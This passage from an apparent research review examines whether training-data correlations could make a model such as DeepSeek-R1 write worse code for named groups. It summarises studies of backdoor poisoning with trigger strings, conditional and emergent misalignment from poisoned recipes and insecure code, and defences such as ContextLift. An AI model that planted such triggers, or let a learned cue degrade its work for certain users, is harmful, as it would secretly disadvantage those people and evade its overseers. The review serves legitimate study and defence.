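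Training data can also influence output without the rates in the two matching. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) took real bugs and their fixes and checked which version had appeared in the models' training data. The models had seen fewer bugs than fixes overall, but they wrote the buggy version more often than the fix in every category, especially when they had seen only the bug. These bugs had already escaped testing and perhaps human review, so they may be unusually natural mistakes. However, one measure of the models' internal probabilities favoured the fix in every category. A study of group names could therefore reach opposite conclusions from a model's probabilities and from the code it writes.

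### Changing one slice of the training text

*Quality In, Quality Out* changed only the fine-tuning data. Testing whether differences in pretraining text survive later training requires varying the pretraining text while keeping the fine-tuning the same. Rubin (2026) did this in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, with small models that use about 180 million parameters per token.

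In every run, 70% of the pretraining text was ordinary Python code. Rubin varied the other 30% among three sources. The first, OpenCodeInstruct, contains programming requests with answers in code. The second, called "curated", has 12 kinds of artificial exercise, such as predicting what a short program prints. The third has 15 simpler exercises, such as reversing a sequence. Every model then received the same fine-tuning on OpenCodeInstruct and made 20 attempts at each of 164 programming problems. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once as the 30% shifted from curated exercises to OpenCodeInstruct.

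| OpenCodeInstruct in the slice | Curated exercises in the slice | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 15.9% (26 of 164) |
| 25% | 75% | 18.9% (31) |
| 50% | 50% | 20.7% (34) |
| 75% | 25% | 22.6% (37) |
| 100% | 0% | 19.5% (32) |

A model pretrained only on ordinary Python solved 27 problems (16.5%). The curated exercises therefore seemed to help when they made up a quarter of the slice, but not when they made up all of it. Rubin suggests that the exercises teach useful operations, while OpenCodeInstruct teaches the format of the final task.

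The differences are small. The best mixture solved only five more problems than OpenCodeInstruct alone. In a similar comparison, a mixture solved six more problems than the model without the extra sources, but the 95% range for the difference was −0.6 to +7.9 points, so the mixture could have been no better. Rubin reports clearer evidence for the best mixture when each model has only five attempts per problem. Each model's score also comes from its best point during fine-tuning, which inflates the scores by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

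The mixture had its clearest effect when a program adjusted it during training, favoring the exercises it estimated would improve the model's predictions fastest. The program soon cut OpenCodeInstruct to less than 5% of the slice, and the resulting models solved 2.4 to 11.0 percentage points fewer problems than models trained on a fixed mixture. In the worst case, the share solved was 9.1% instead of 20.1%. So the mixture can have a large effect even after identical fine-tuning. The models got better at predicting some of their training text without getting better at writing code. An experimenter who only checked whether a model had learned to predict buggy code after a name could likewise mistake better prediction for a change in the code the model writes.

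We learn less about bad code from Rubin's experiment, because it varied the kind of text rather than the share of bugs. The slice also had a fixed size, so adding text from one source meant removing text from another. When a model improved, the cause might have been either the addition or the removal. A study of bad code has the same problem if it replaces good files with unrelated buggy ones. Replacing a sound program with a buggy version of the same program avoids the problem, because the tasks and the amount of text stay the same.

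### When nothing marks the bad code

In *Bridging Generation and Training*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 papers on defects in training data and in generated code, and they note that few studies isolate one property of the data while keeping the model and the way it generates code the same. *Quality In, Quality Out* comes close to this, but its bad examples had no label that would let the model predict which functions would be bad.

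The experiment therefore measures a difference between two models, not a quality gap between groups, since a model can get worse overall while treating every group alike. In the invented dataset from earlier, a dose of 50% would give the group a gap of 30 points under calibrated imitation. If the model ignored the name instead, the 300 extra buggy files would raise its rate of buggy code for everyone from 20% to only 20.3%, which hardly any test would detect. Experiments with unmarked code can't show which would happen.

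The dataset in *Quality In, Quality Out* would also be poorly suited to looking for a gap after the fact. The researchers deleted comments inside the code, where a programmer might well mention a client or a region. They also tried to remove other languages by dropping every function whose description contained a character outside the basic English set. Both steps suit a study of code quality, but they remove much of the text that could link code to a group.

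The experiments on facts and pronouns link one word to another, such as "Picasa" to "Google" or "nurse" to "she". Bad code has no single word that identifies it. It could be an outdated method in one file and a missing check in another, so the model would have to learn that many different mistakes go with the same name. Joshi and colleagues' experiment with invented agents shows that a model can learn something like this when one source is almost always right and another almost always wrong. Nobody has shown it with real code and a modest difference in quality.

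It is also unclear how later training would affect such a link. Fine-tuning on cleaned functions cut DeepSeek-Coder's low-quality output from 7.09% to 2.16%, and it might also remove a gap between groups. But if the clean examples never mention a particular group, the model's code could improve more for ordinary prompts than for prompts that name that group. The gap would then widen even as the model's average quality improved.

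## Trigger strings and topics tied to bad outputs

Editing a corpus and retraining a model on it is expensive, so many researchers use fine-tuning instead, which takes only a few thousand examples and lets them choose which words accompany the bad ones. In most of these experiments, a secret string or a topic always comes with bad outputs. One experiment is closer to the case of group names, because it pairs mentions of identity with toxic comments and varies how consistently the two appear together.

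### Identity mentions in toxic comments

In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to sort online comments into toxic and harmless. In part of the training set, toxic comments mentioned an identity, such as a religion, and harmless comments did not. The rest reversed this pattern. The researchers varied the share of the 4,526 comments that fit the pattern, using 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%.

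| Comments that fit the pattern | Toxic share with an identity mention | Toxic share without one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 5.4 |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 81 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | Infinite |

The last three columns are calculated on the assumptions that toxic and harmless comments are equally common inside and outside the pattern, and that the harmless comments inside it never mention an identity.

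At 50%, the mention carries no information, so that model is a proper control. The next step, an odds ratio of 5.4, is already large. With a base rate of 20%, it would mean that 58% of the files with a group's name were buggy, compared with 25% in the earlier example of a weak correlation.

As the correlation grew, the models stayed accurate on new comments that fit the pattern. To test whether they still relied on the meaning of the comments, Han and colleagues rewrote comments that a model had labelled correctly. Some rewrites changed the meaning enough to change the correct label, and others changed only the wording. The researchers scored each model by how often its label changed when the meaning changed, minus how often it changed when only the wording did. This score fell as the correlation grew, which suggests that the models relied more on the identity mention and less on what the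 comment said.

A tester whose prompts contain the same correlation as the training data could therefore miss the problem. The exceptions are more informative, and on those, accuracy and the score moved together. But the exceptions were also more ambiguous, because they only had to fall on the right side of 0.5, while comments that fit the pattern had toxicity scores above 0.8 or below 0.2. There were 200 test comments of each kind, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points. The models also only chose a label, which is much simpler than writing a program.

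### Copying answers or comparing them

The effect of a correlation may also depend on the training method. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three methods in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. KTO, a related method, trains the model on answers marked as good or bad.

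The researchers built nine datasets with misleading patterns and made each pattern apply to either 10% or 90% of the examples. They trained 162 Llama models on these datasets, using three model sizes for each. The table shows average accuracy on four of the datasets at 10% and at 90%.

| Pattern in the training data | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred reply to a question about a passage is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
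| Correct answers come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Correct answers to maths problems are between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |

An irrelevant date did almost no harm. Training on "no answer" lowered scores by 35.7 points with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy answers, but by only 2.5 points with DPO, where it learns to compare them. If the same is true of code, a few hundred bad programs for a group could do more damage in supervised fine-tuning data than in DPO data.

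Some of the larger decline under supervised fine-tuning may be due to more training. It went through the data three times, while the other methods went through it once, and its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was four to seven times higher. Because the patterns were mostly in the answers, the experiment compares whole models rather than prompts with and without a cue.

### How many documents a secret string needs

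Attackers can plant a trigger in training text, usually a string that occurs nowhere else, to make a model misbehave whenever a prompt contains it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many planted documents this takes. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio. The rest, which had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained at half or twice that ratio. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a string to gibberish, and each combination of settings was run with three training seeds.

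The researchers measured how unpredictable the models' writing became after the string, on a scale where an increase of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the attack worked at every model size, and the increase was over 200 by the end of training. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model.

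Souly and colleagues also tested a string that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%. As before, success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. A similar-looking string did not cause the switch. Planted examples were less effective when many of them fell in the same batch, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the link. This is another reason to spread buggy files evenly through training.

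### Why the count doesn't carry over to names

The near-constant count is consistent with calibrated imitation. Text without the trigger string gives a model no information about what follows it, so adding more such text should make little difference.

A group's name is different because many existing documents already contain it. Suppose that n code files mention a name and that a share b of them are buggy. If someone adds k buggy files that mention the name, the new rate is

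P(bad | name) = (bn + k) / (n + k),

and the predicted gap, compared with a base rate of b, is

quality gap = k(1 − b) / (n + k).

This formula doesn't include the total size of the corpus. For a secret string, n is zero and k cancels out, so the gap is 1 − b once the model has trained on enough files to learn the link. For a name, the gap depends on how many files already mention it. The table uses a base rate of 20%.

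| Existing code files with the name | Gap after adding 250 buggy files | Buggy files needed for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 points | Only as many as the model needs to learn the link |
| 1,000 | 16 points | 67 |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 667 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 6,667 |

A larger corpus usually contains more files that mention the group, so the number of buggy files has to grow too. Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 bad files about Tibet are enough to damage a model's code for Tibetans.

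The formula leaves out mentions of the name outside code, but they might make the link to bad code harder to learn, since the model has to predict many other things from the same name.

Models also learn to link gibberish to a trigger unusually easily. A model that has learned the trigger can predict the rest of the document much better, whereas a buggy file may differ from a sound one in a single line. Gibberish also almost never appears without the trigger, while buggy code is common.

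Ordinary words can become triggers, though. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack on the language model T5 that needed as few as 100 fine-tuning examples to give arbitrary words and phrases negative associations.

### Poisoned fish recipes

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tied bad examples to an ordinary topic. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes that included something poisonous if the dish contained fish or seafood and were safe otherwise. The poisoned recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training set.

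The researchers then asked eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, instead of asking for recipes. Another model judged whether the answers were misaligned, for example because they gave harmful advice or endorsed extreme views. The researchers also asked a version of each question that mentioned fish or the sea. The table gives three of the results for GPT-4o with 20% poisoned recipes.

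| Question | Misaligned answers, plain version | Misaligned answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| What to do when bored (on a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |
| Whom to invite from history to a dinner party (with seafood) | 0% | 1.4% |

These results concern how harmful the model is in general, while CrowdStrike's finding concerns how well the model does the task it was given. A model could be bad in one respect and not in the other.

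The researchers sampled only 100 answers per question, so 8.7% is about nine answers and 1.4% is one or two. The evidence across questions is stronger, because the sea versions produced more misaligned answers on average at all three shares and in both models. However, according to an appendix, GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers to several plain questions, even with 10% poisoned recipes. This contradicts the main text's statement that the plain questions never produced such answers.

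Every fish recipe in the training set was poisoned and every other recipe was safe, so the dose, in the sense used here, was always 100%, not 10%, 20% or 30%, and the base rate was 0%. The researchers varied only the number of bad examples. More bad examples led to more misaligned answers, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if, say, 25% of the fish recipes and 20% of the others were poisoned.

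The models had presumably read a huge number of harmless texts about fish before this fine-tuning, so the marker purity of "fish" was tiny over their whole training. They still learned the link, so purity within the latest stage of training may matter more than purity overall. If so, a fine-tuning set that contains a group's name only in bad examples could make the name a marker of bad work, even if most mentions of the group are harmless.

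### Mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations and varied the share of code. They asked the model the same general questions with and without a system prompt telling it to format its answer as a piece of Python text.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers without the coding prompt | Misaligned answers with it |
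|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, the curve rises steeply at first and then almost flattens, with an increase of only 2.7 points between 20% and 90% insecure code. Even a mix with 5% insecure code produced some misaligned answers with the coding prompt. The curve resembles the saturating one described earlier, but its horizontal axis is again the amount of bad code, not the share of bad examples among those with the marker.

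The averages hide large differences between individual questions. On some, misaligned answers appeared abruptly above a certain share of insecure code. On others, including one in which the model is offered a single wish, they were most common at an intermediate share and became rarer as the researchers added more insecure code. The researchers trained six models instead of three at the 20%, 50% and 90% shares, and the 95% ranges for the highest and lowest points did not overlap. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the researchers don't know the cause.

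Averaging over coding tasks could hide differences in the same way in an experiment on group names. A single task could also show a smaller gap at a higher dose, which someone might mistake for evidence against the uneven-data explanation.

### Cues that never appeared in training

As with the coding prompt, misaligned answers became more common when Dubiński and colleagues put the question inside a code template or added a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The note had a weaker effect, but it is the closest of these cues to naming a group because it only describes the user.

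The researchers also fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, a later model from the company behind DeepSeek-R1, on a mix of ordinary conversations and bad advice about computer security. Its answers looked fine when they asked questions on their own. When they added a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, the model gave some misaligned answers, and these became more common as the share of bad advice in the training data grew. So a phrase about someone's level of experience can trigger bad behaviour that a model learned from examples in a related context.

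A cue can also trigger misaligned answers when the training data includes a seemingly acceptable reason for the bad examples. In one dataset, users openly asked for insecure code to use in teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but an average of 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question was framed as material for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

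Sometimes prompts that differed from the trained trigger also produced the bad outputs. In one case, a small number of training examples had GPT-4.1 answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have, all with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With that prompt, the models later gave their name as Hitler almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", models that differed only in their training seed gave their name as Hitler between 0% and 90% of the time.

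Souly and colleagues' trigger was far more precise, because a similar-looking string did not make the model switch languages. Their string was meaningless, while an instruction shares words, form and meaning with many other instructions. Group names also have related words, so an effect could spread from one name to another. The large differences between seeds are another reason to train several models at each dose.

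### Good examples added later

After a model has learned from bad examples, its developer will normally train it further on good ones. Souly and colleagues tested a simple version of this by continuing to train their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger worked almost every time at the start, then slowly became less reliable. The rate of decline varied with how the planted examples had been distributed among the batches. One model's trigger weakened faster than another's at first but was more reliable after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three such comparisons, the researchers draw no conclusion about the cause.

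Training on clean text of this kind also differs from the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. They cite earlier research suggesting that gibberish triggers can survive both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, which the researchers say is ten times higher than without it. That is about ten answers in 2,400, compared with perhaps one or two, and most of them were to two of the eight questions.

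The order of training seems to matter a great deal. When insecure code made up 20% of a single mixed dataset, the coding prompt produced misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, compared with 0.41% when the good examples came last. The comparison isn't exact because the total amounts of code and conversation differed, but the result fits the Pythia experiment, in which editing the last 7% of the training text had a disproportionate effect on the model's pronouns. If a group's name is linked to bad code only in pretraining, a long period of good examples afterwards may remove most of the gap.

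The link also persisted in other models. GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers with the coding prompt after 10,000 good examples, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so after about 43,000.

### Good examples that contain the cue

Good examples may fail to break the link between a cue and bad answers because they never include the cue. Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested this in *ContextLift* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 5,400 examples of bad advice about computer security, law or medicine. They added 1,080 general requests with good answers, which is a common defence. The topic of the bad advice still appeared only with bad answers, so the model could use it as a cue for them.

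The ContextLift method changes half of the added examples. It takes opening sentences from the bad-advice set, in which users describe their situation, and attaches them to copies of the other half. In one copy, a user overwhelmed by security alerts asks for the Instagram account of Elsa from *Frozen*. The copies keep their good answers, so the cue now also occurs in clean text, as a group's name normally would.

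Mai and Kaczér then asked general questions, each preceded by a sentence describing a situation in the relevant field. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Good examples added | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| 1,080 general examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| 540 general examples, plus exact copies | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| 540 general examples, plus copies with everyday sentences | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
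| 540 general examples, plus copies with sentences from the bad-advice set (ContextLift) | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Compared with the general examples alone, ContextLift reduced misaligned answers by 78% to 86%. (The first row probably exaggerates the starting point, because the rates leave out incoherent answers, which made up about 40% of that model's output.)

Surprisingly few clean uses of the cue were enough to weaken it as a trigger. If all 5,400 bad examples count as uses of the topic, the 540 clean copies reduced its marker purity (the share of uses that occur in bad examples) only from 100% to 91%. But the cue in the test was an opening sentence about the user's situation, and only 7% to 15% of the bad examples had one. Counting only those, purity fell to roughly 40% to 59%. The result supports the idea that a name that also appears in many good examples is a much weaker trigger than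 a secret string. It doesn't show how the effect declines as purity falls, because Mai and Kaczér changed purity in a single step.

Everyday sentences unrelated to security, law or medicine achieved about three-quarters of the improvement over exact copies. The model had apparently learned, in large part, that a bad answer follows when the user first describes any situation. The same problem could easily arise with group names. If the phrase "for a company in Lhasa" appears only in buggy examples and the sound ones name no company, the model may learn to write worse code for any company. To prevent this, the sound examples need phrases of the same form with other names.

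ContextLift also worked when the bad advice was a small minority. With 600 bad examples among 5,400 ordinary conversations and no other defence, the sentences produced misaligned answers 11.5% to 22.0% of the time. ContextLift reduced this to between 2.0% and 4.1%, although only 31 to 77 of its 600 copies contained a sentence from the bad advice.

### Bad character and bad workmanship

Mai and Kaczér also tested the quality of the model's advice in the field on which they had trained it, using 50 new requests. With ContextLift, 92.9% to 98.6% of the answers were still bad, about the same as with the general examples. The method had stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to unrelated questions, but the model still gave bad advice in the trained field. Someone who tested only the general questions would think the problem was almost fixed.

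The quality of the advice followed the training data fairly closely. Every training example in the field was bad, and so was nearly every new answer. Even when only 600 of the 6,000 examples were bad, between 77% and 96% of the answers to requests in that field were bad. This is closer to calibrated imitation than any of the results for character. But a group's name, unlike the field of a request, is usually irrelevant to the task, so a model has much less reason to use it.

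The poisoned fish recipes show the difference more clearly. Mai and Kaczér trained Qwen2.5-7B without a defence on Dubiński and colleagues' recipes, 20% of which were poisoned.

| Prompt | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| General question | 5.4% |
| General question after an everyday sentence | 7.5% |
| General question after a sentence about the sea | 17.8% |
| General question after a sentence about cooking | 25.3% |
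| Request for a new fish recipe | 74.8% |

All the fish recipes in the training set were poisoned, but most of the recipes overall were safe. A model that matched those rates would react far more strongly to prompts about the sea than to prompts about cooking, but this model reacted more strongly to cooking. Its bad character seems to depend on how closely a prompt resembles the training examples, rather than on how often that kind of prompt led to a bad answer. A dose-response curve for misaligned answers therefore doesn't reliably predict the curve for buggy code.

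The two outcomes can also be hard to separate. Mai and Kaczér read the misaligned answers that remained after ContextLift and found that in 74% to 90% of them, the model had responded to the opening sentence instead of the question. For example, it gave bad medical advice to someone who had mentioned a health problem in passing. Their scoring counted this as bad character, but the model was giving bad answers on its narrow task when the question was about something else.

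Fine-tuning on insecure code alone had little effect on the character of Qwen2.5-7B. The model gave misaligned answers to 5.3% of the general questions, and to 11.8% with a cue. Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures with 5% and 20% insecure code had no noticeable effect on it. A small model could learn to write insecure code and still seem harmless in conversation, so an experiment on group names has to test the code the model writes.

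The distinction also provides a test of CrowdStrike's suggestion that DeepSeek-R1's gap resembles emergent misalignment. If the suggestion is right, mentioning Tibet should also make the model's answers to unrelated questions more harmful. If the model is imitating worse code that appeared near the name in its training data, the effect should be mostly limited to code.

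## How strong the correlation could be in real training data

If DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for Tibet because it learned from worse code that mentioned Tibet, the size of the gap indicates how much worse that code had to be. CrowdStrike's rates of 19% for a plain prompt and 27.2% for an industrial control system in Tibet give an odds ratio of

(0.272 / 0.728) / (0.19 / 0.81) ≈ 1.59.

Measured against the 22.8% for control systems with no place named, it is about 1.27.

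In the simplest case, the training files were vulnerable at the same rates as the model's answers. About 27% of files that mentioned Tibet would then have been vulnerable, compared with 19% or 23% of similar files that didn't. Someone who read ten files of each kind would probably not notice a difference of four to eight percentage points.

Chance adds a lot of uncertainty. If each rate comes from 250 independent responses, the 95% range is 1.05 to 2.43 for the larger odds ratio and 0.84 to 1.90 for the smaller. The second range includes 1, so the training data may have contained no association.

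### How other clues change the answer

Other clues in a prompt can move the model's rate of bad code far from the training average, so the rate in DeepSeek's training files was probably not 19% or 23%. If those clues are independent of the name among files of the same quality, the two odds ratios still apply. The table converts the ratios to bad files per hundred at three base rates and shows how many files must mention the name before the excess reaches two standard errors.

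| Bad files per hundred without the name | With the name, odds ratio 1.27 | With the name, odds ratio 1.59 | Files needed for the excess to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 1,230 or 250 |
| 20 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 390 or 90 |
| 40 | 45.8 | 51.5 | 290 or 70 |

The model may also rely on other clues in the prompt instead of the name. If it therefore uses only half of the name's effect on the log-odds, each odds ratio in the training data would have to be squared, giving about 1.6 or 2.5. With a base rate of 20%, that means 29 or 39 bad files per hundred.

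A low decoding temperature has the opposite effect. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds of a single choice between a safe and an unsafe line, so odds ratios of only 1.12 or 1.26 would be enough. CrowdStrike doesn't say what temperature it used. Depending on these assumptions, the training data would need an odds ratio between about 1.1 and 2.5. This range doesn't account for chance variation in the measured rates.

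### Where a name can appear in code

A model can only learn about a difference between regions from the text it reads. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (Forsgren, 2021) reports that GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, estimates a developer's country from their last known location. That information belongs to the account and does not appear in the source file. Buggy code from a programmer in Lhasa who never mentions Tibet therefore adds nothing to the link between "Tibet" and bad code.

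Author fields are another possible source. According to its 2022 description, *The Stack*, a large public collection of code for training models, contains personal names and email addresses and keeps the licence notices at the top of files. But developers may remove names before training. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes software that redacts names, usernames and email addresses from source code. Names in licence notices may remain, because authors usually provide them voluntarily and they may not need masking, according to *StarCoder* (2023). Even then, the model would have to connect a Uyghur programmer's name with the word "Uyghurs" in a prompt.

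Comments and strings (text that a program displays or stores) can more easily indicate a place or group. *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here* (Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu, 2026) measured how often different parts of a file contain non-English text, using a monthly sample of 385 GitHub contributions that added new files.

| Part of the code | Files with non-English text, 2015 | Files with non-English text, 2025 |
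|---|---|---|
| Comments | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| Strings | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| Identifiers (names that programmers give to variables and similar items) | 0.14% | 0.28% |

These figures cover only languages with non-Latin scripts, so they leave out Spanish and French. They also measure the language of the text, not whether it mentions a group, so they include Chinese comments, which usually name no group, and miss English comments that name Tibet. Still, the figures suggest that an experimenter should put group names in comments and strings, not in variable names.

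Bhuiyan and colleagues also measured the languages of discussions on GitHub. Chinese averaged 3.8% of messages over the decade. Greek averaged 0.01%, the lowest of the ten languages with a reported average. Tibetan and Uyghur are not among the ten, but the detection software recognises only 75 languages and may not cover them.

### Names on blacklists

The closest evidence on group names in code comes from research on censorship. *The effect of information controls on developers in China* (Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and Ruan, 2018) reports more than 1,000 blacklists of Chinese keywords in files collected from GitHub, with over 200,000 different keywords between them. The topics included Falun Gong, political movements and criticism of the government, according to *An analysis of censorship in Chinese open source projects* (2018), a summary by Citizen Lab, the Canadian research group behind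 the work.

Falun Gong appears in public code, but some files mention it in order to block it. Such a file may contain hundreds of banned words and no bugs. A model trained on it could learn that Falun Gong is something to suppress, which would support the inferred-badness explanation rather than the uneven-data one. A count of every file containing the name would not separate the two explanations.

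Neither study gives the share of code files that mention Falun Gong, Tibet or Uyghurs. The blacklists also contain Chinese keywords, while CrowdStrike wrote its prompts in English, as TechSpot notes. An association with the Chinese name might carry over to the English one, but the lists don't show that it does.

Most mentions of these groups are presumably in news articles and encyclopedias, which contain no code to imitate. If a name occurs a million times in a training set but in only 50 code files, the model has only 50 examples to learn from about how good that group's code is. The table above suggests this is too few for any of the modest associations it lists. The other 999,950 mentions could still contribute to inferred badness. For instance, a news report about a hacked charity connects the charity with poor security without containing any code.

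### Evidence that quality varies between places

In *Geographic Variation in Stack Overflow Code Quality*, Zolduoarrati, Licorish and Stanger (2026) ran automatic checkers for five programming languages on nearly two million pieces of code from answers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. They then calculated the number of problems per line for each US state. States with higher incomes and more equal wealth tended to have better code. But a region with few software companies doesn't necessarily produce worse code. Maine, which has little technology industry, had fewer reliability and performance problems, while California's rate of reliability problems was moderate.

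These results can't be turned into an odds ratio for a group. The correlation between a state's income and its code quality measures how consistently the two vary together, so even a strong correlation can accompany a tiny difference in bugs. Some of the correlations may also be accidental. The researchers compared each social indicator with 20 combinations of programming language and problem type and kept results with p-values of 0.05 or less. If an indicator had no real effect, about one of its 20 comparisons would meet that threshold by chance.

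Differences between American states are also weak evidence about Tibet or Xinjiang. Someone answering from Maine rarely has a reason to mention Maine, so a model might never connect the code's quality with the state.

Evidence about individual developers is more mixed. In most of the projects examined in *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018), developers who had contributed more introduced bugs in a smaller share of their contributions. This relationship was very strong in the Android version of Signal, a messaging app. However, *On Relating Technical, Social Factors, and the Introduction of Bugs* (2018) notes that earlier studies reached contradictory conclusions about experience.

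The earlier invented example assumed that beginners write much worse code than experts, with bugs in 40% of beginners' files and 10% of experts' files. It also assumed that beginners wrote a third of ordinary files. Under those assumptions, beginners would have to write about 47% of the files that mention the group to produce an odds ratio of 1.27, and about 62% to produce one of 1.59. A share of 47% is easy to imagine for a small group with few professional programmers, but 62% would be much harder to reach.

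### Differences that have nothing to do with the group

A group's code could also look worse because of the programming languages it uses. Zolduoarrati and colleagues found large differences in the share of code with at least one security warning.

| Programming language | Code with a security warning | Most common warning |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | 29.0% | Requesting every column in a database table |
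| JavaScript | 11.5% | Using square brackets to access part of an object |
| Python | 7.9% | Using a standard random-number generator |
| Java | 1.3% | Leaving a shared value open to change |
| Ruby | 0.8% | Opening a file or web address from unchecked input |

The Java figure covers only the small share of examples that would compile. Each language had its own checker. Many of the warnings are not serious; for example, requesting every column is usually harmless. The flaw in the Lhasa example, building a database command by joining pieces of text, accounted for only 2.9% of the SQL warnings.

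Suppose 40% of one group's files are SQL and the rest are Python, while everyone else's files are 20% SQL and 80% Python. With these warning rates, 16.3% of the group's files would be flagged, compared with 12.1% of everyone else's. The odds ratio is 1.42, even though the group's programmers are exactly as good as everyone else in both languages.

This kind of association would do little to explain CrowdStrike's gap, because the tasks were the same with and without the name. If the code is already known to be SQL, the group's preference for SQL adds no information about the risk. Researchers comparing training files therefore have to compare files in the same language that do similar jobs.

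The age of the code raises a similar problem. Non-English comments have become more common since 2015, so files that contain them are newer on average and more likely to include AI-written code. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of how people use AI coding agents, found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in "vibe-coded" contributions, where people largely left the programming to the agent, and 0.12 in contributions written by people alone. If vibe coding produced 20% of one group's lines and 10% of everyone else's, the group would have about 23% more vulnerabilities per line. This is unlikely to have caused the gap in DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, but it could affect models trained on more recent code.

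The data may also include student work. Bhuiyan and colleagues think the high share of non-English comments in Python (17.1% of files in 2025) is probably due in part to its use in schools, though they did not identify which files students wrote. If they are right, Python files with comments in a local language may contain more beginners' mistakes than professional code from the same country.

Projects also differ in size and in how much attention they get. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that projects discussed mostly in English had more contributors than other projects, which could mean that more people look for bugs. But the English-language projects took a median of 7.17 days to resolve a reported issue, versus 3.39 days for the others. They may have been slower because they received more reports. Either way, being less popular or using another language is poor evidence that a project is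 badly maintained.

### What filtering does to the association

Developers usually filter code before training on it. Filtering out bad files makes the gap smaller in percentage points, but it doesn't necessarily change the odds ratio. Let b be the share of bad files that the filter keeps and g the share of good files that it keeps, with a subscript of 1 for files that contain the name and 0 for files that don't. Then

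new odds ratio = old odds ratio × (b₁ / g₁) / (b₀ / g₀).

If the filter works equally well on both kinds of file, the last part equals 1 and the odds ratio stays the same. In the invented dataset, a filter that removed 80% of the buggy files of each kind would reduce the dose from 25% to 6.3% and the base rate from 20% to 4.8%. The gap would shrink from 5 percentage points to 1.5, but the odds ratio would still be 1.33.

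A filter that worked less well for the group could strengthen the association. If it removed only 60% of the buggy files with the name, 11.8% of the remaining files with the name would be buggy and the odds ratio would double to 2.67. The odds ratio would also double if the filter caught bugs equally well but wrongly removed half of the group's good files. This could happen if a developer trained the filter mostly on code with English comments and it gave low scores to files with comments in other languages.

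Filtering by popularity could have a different effect. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that English-language projects on GitHub had a median of 36 stars, which users give to projects they like, compared with 12 for projects that mix languages and 2 for projects in other languages. If a developer kept only projects with at least ten stars, more than half of those in other languages would be removed, but less than half of the English ones. The remaining projects in other languages might be unusually good, which would weaken the association. If stars had little to do with quality, the odds ratio would stay the same but the model would have fewer examples.

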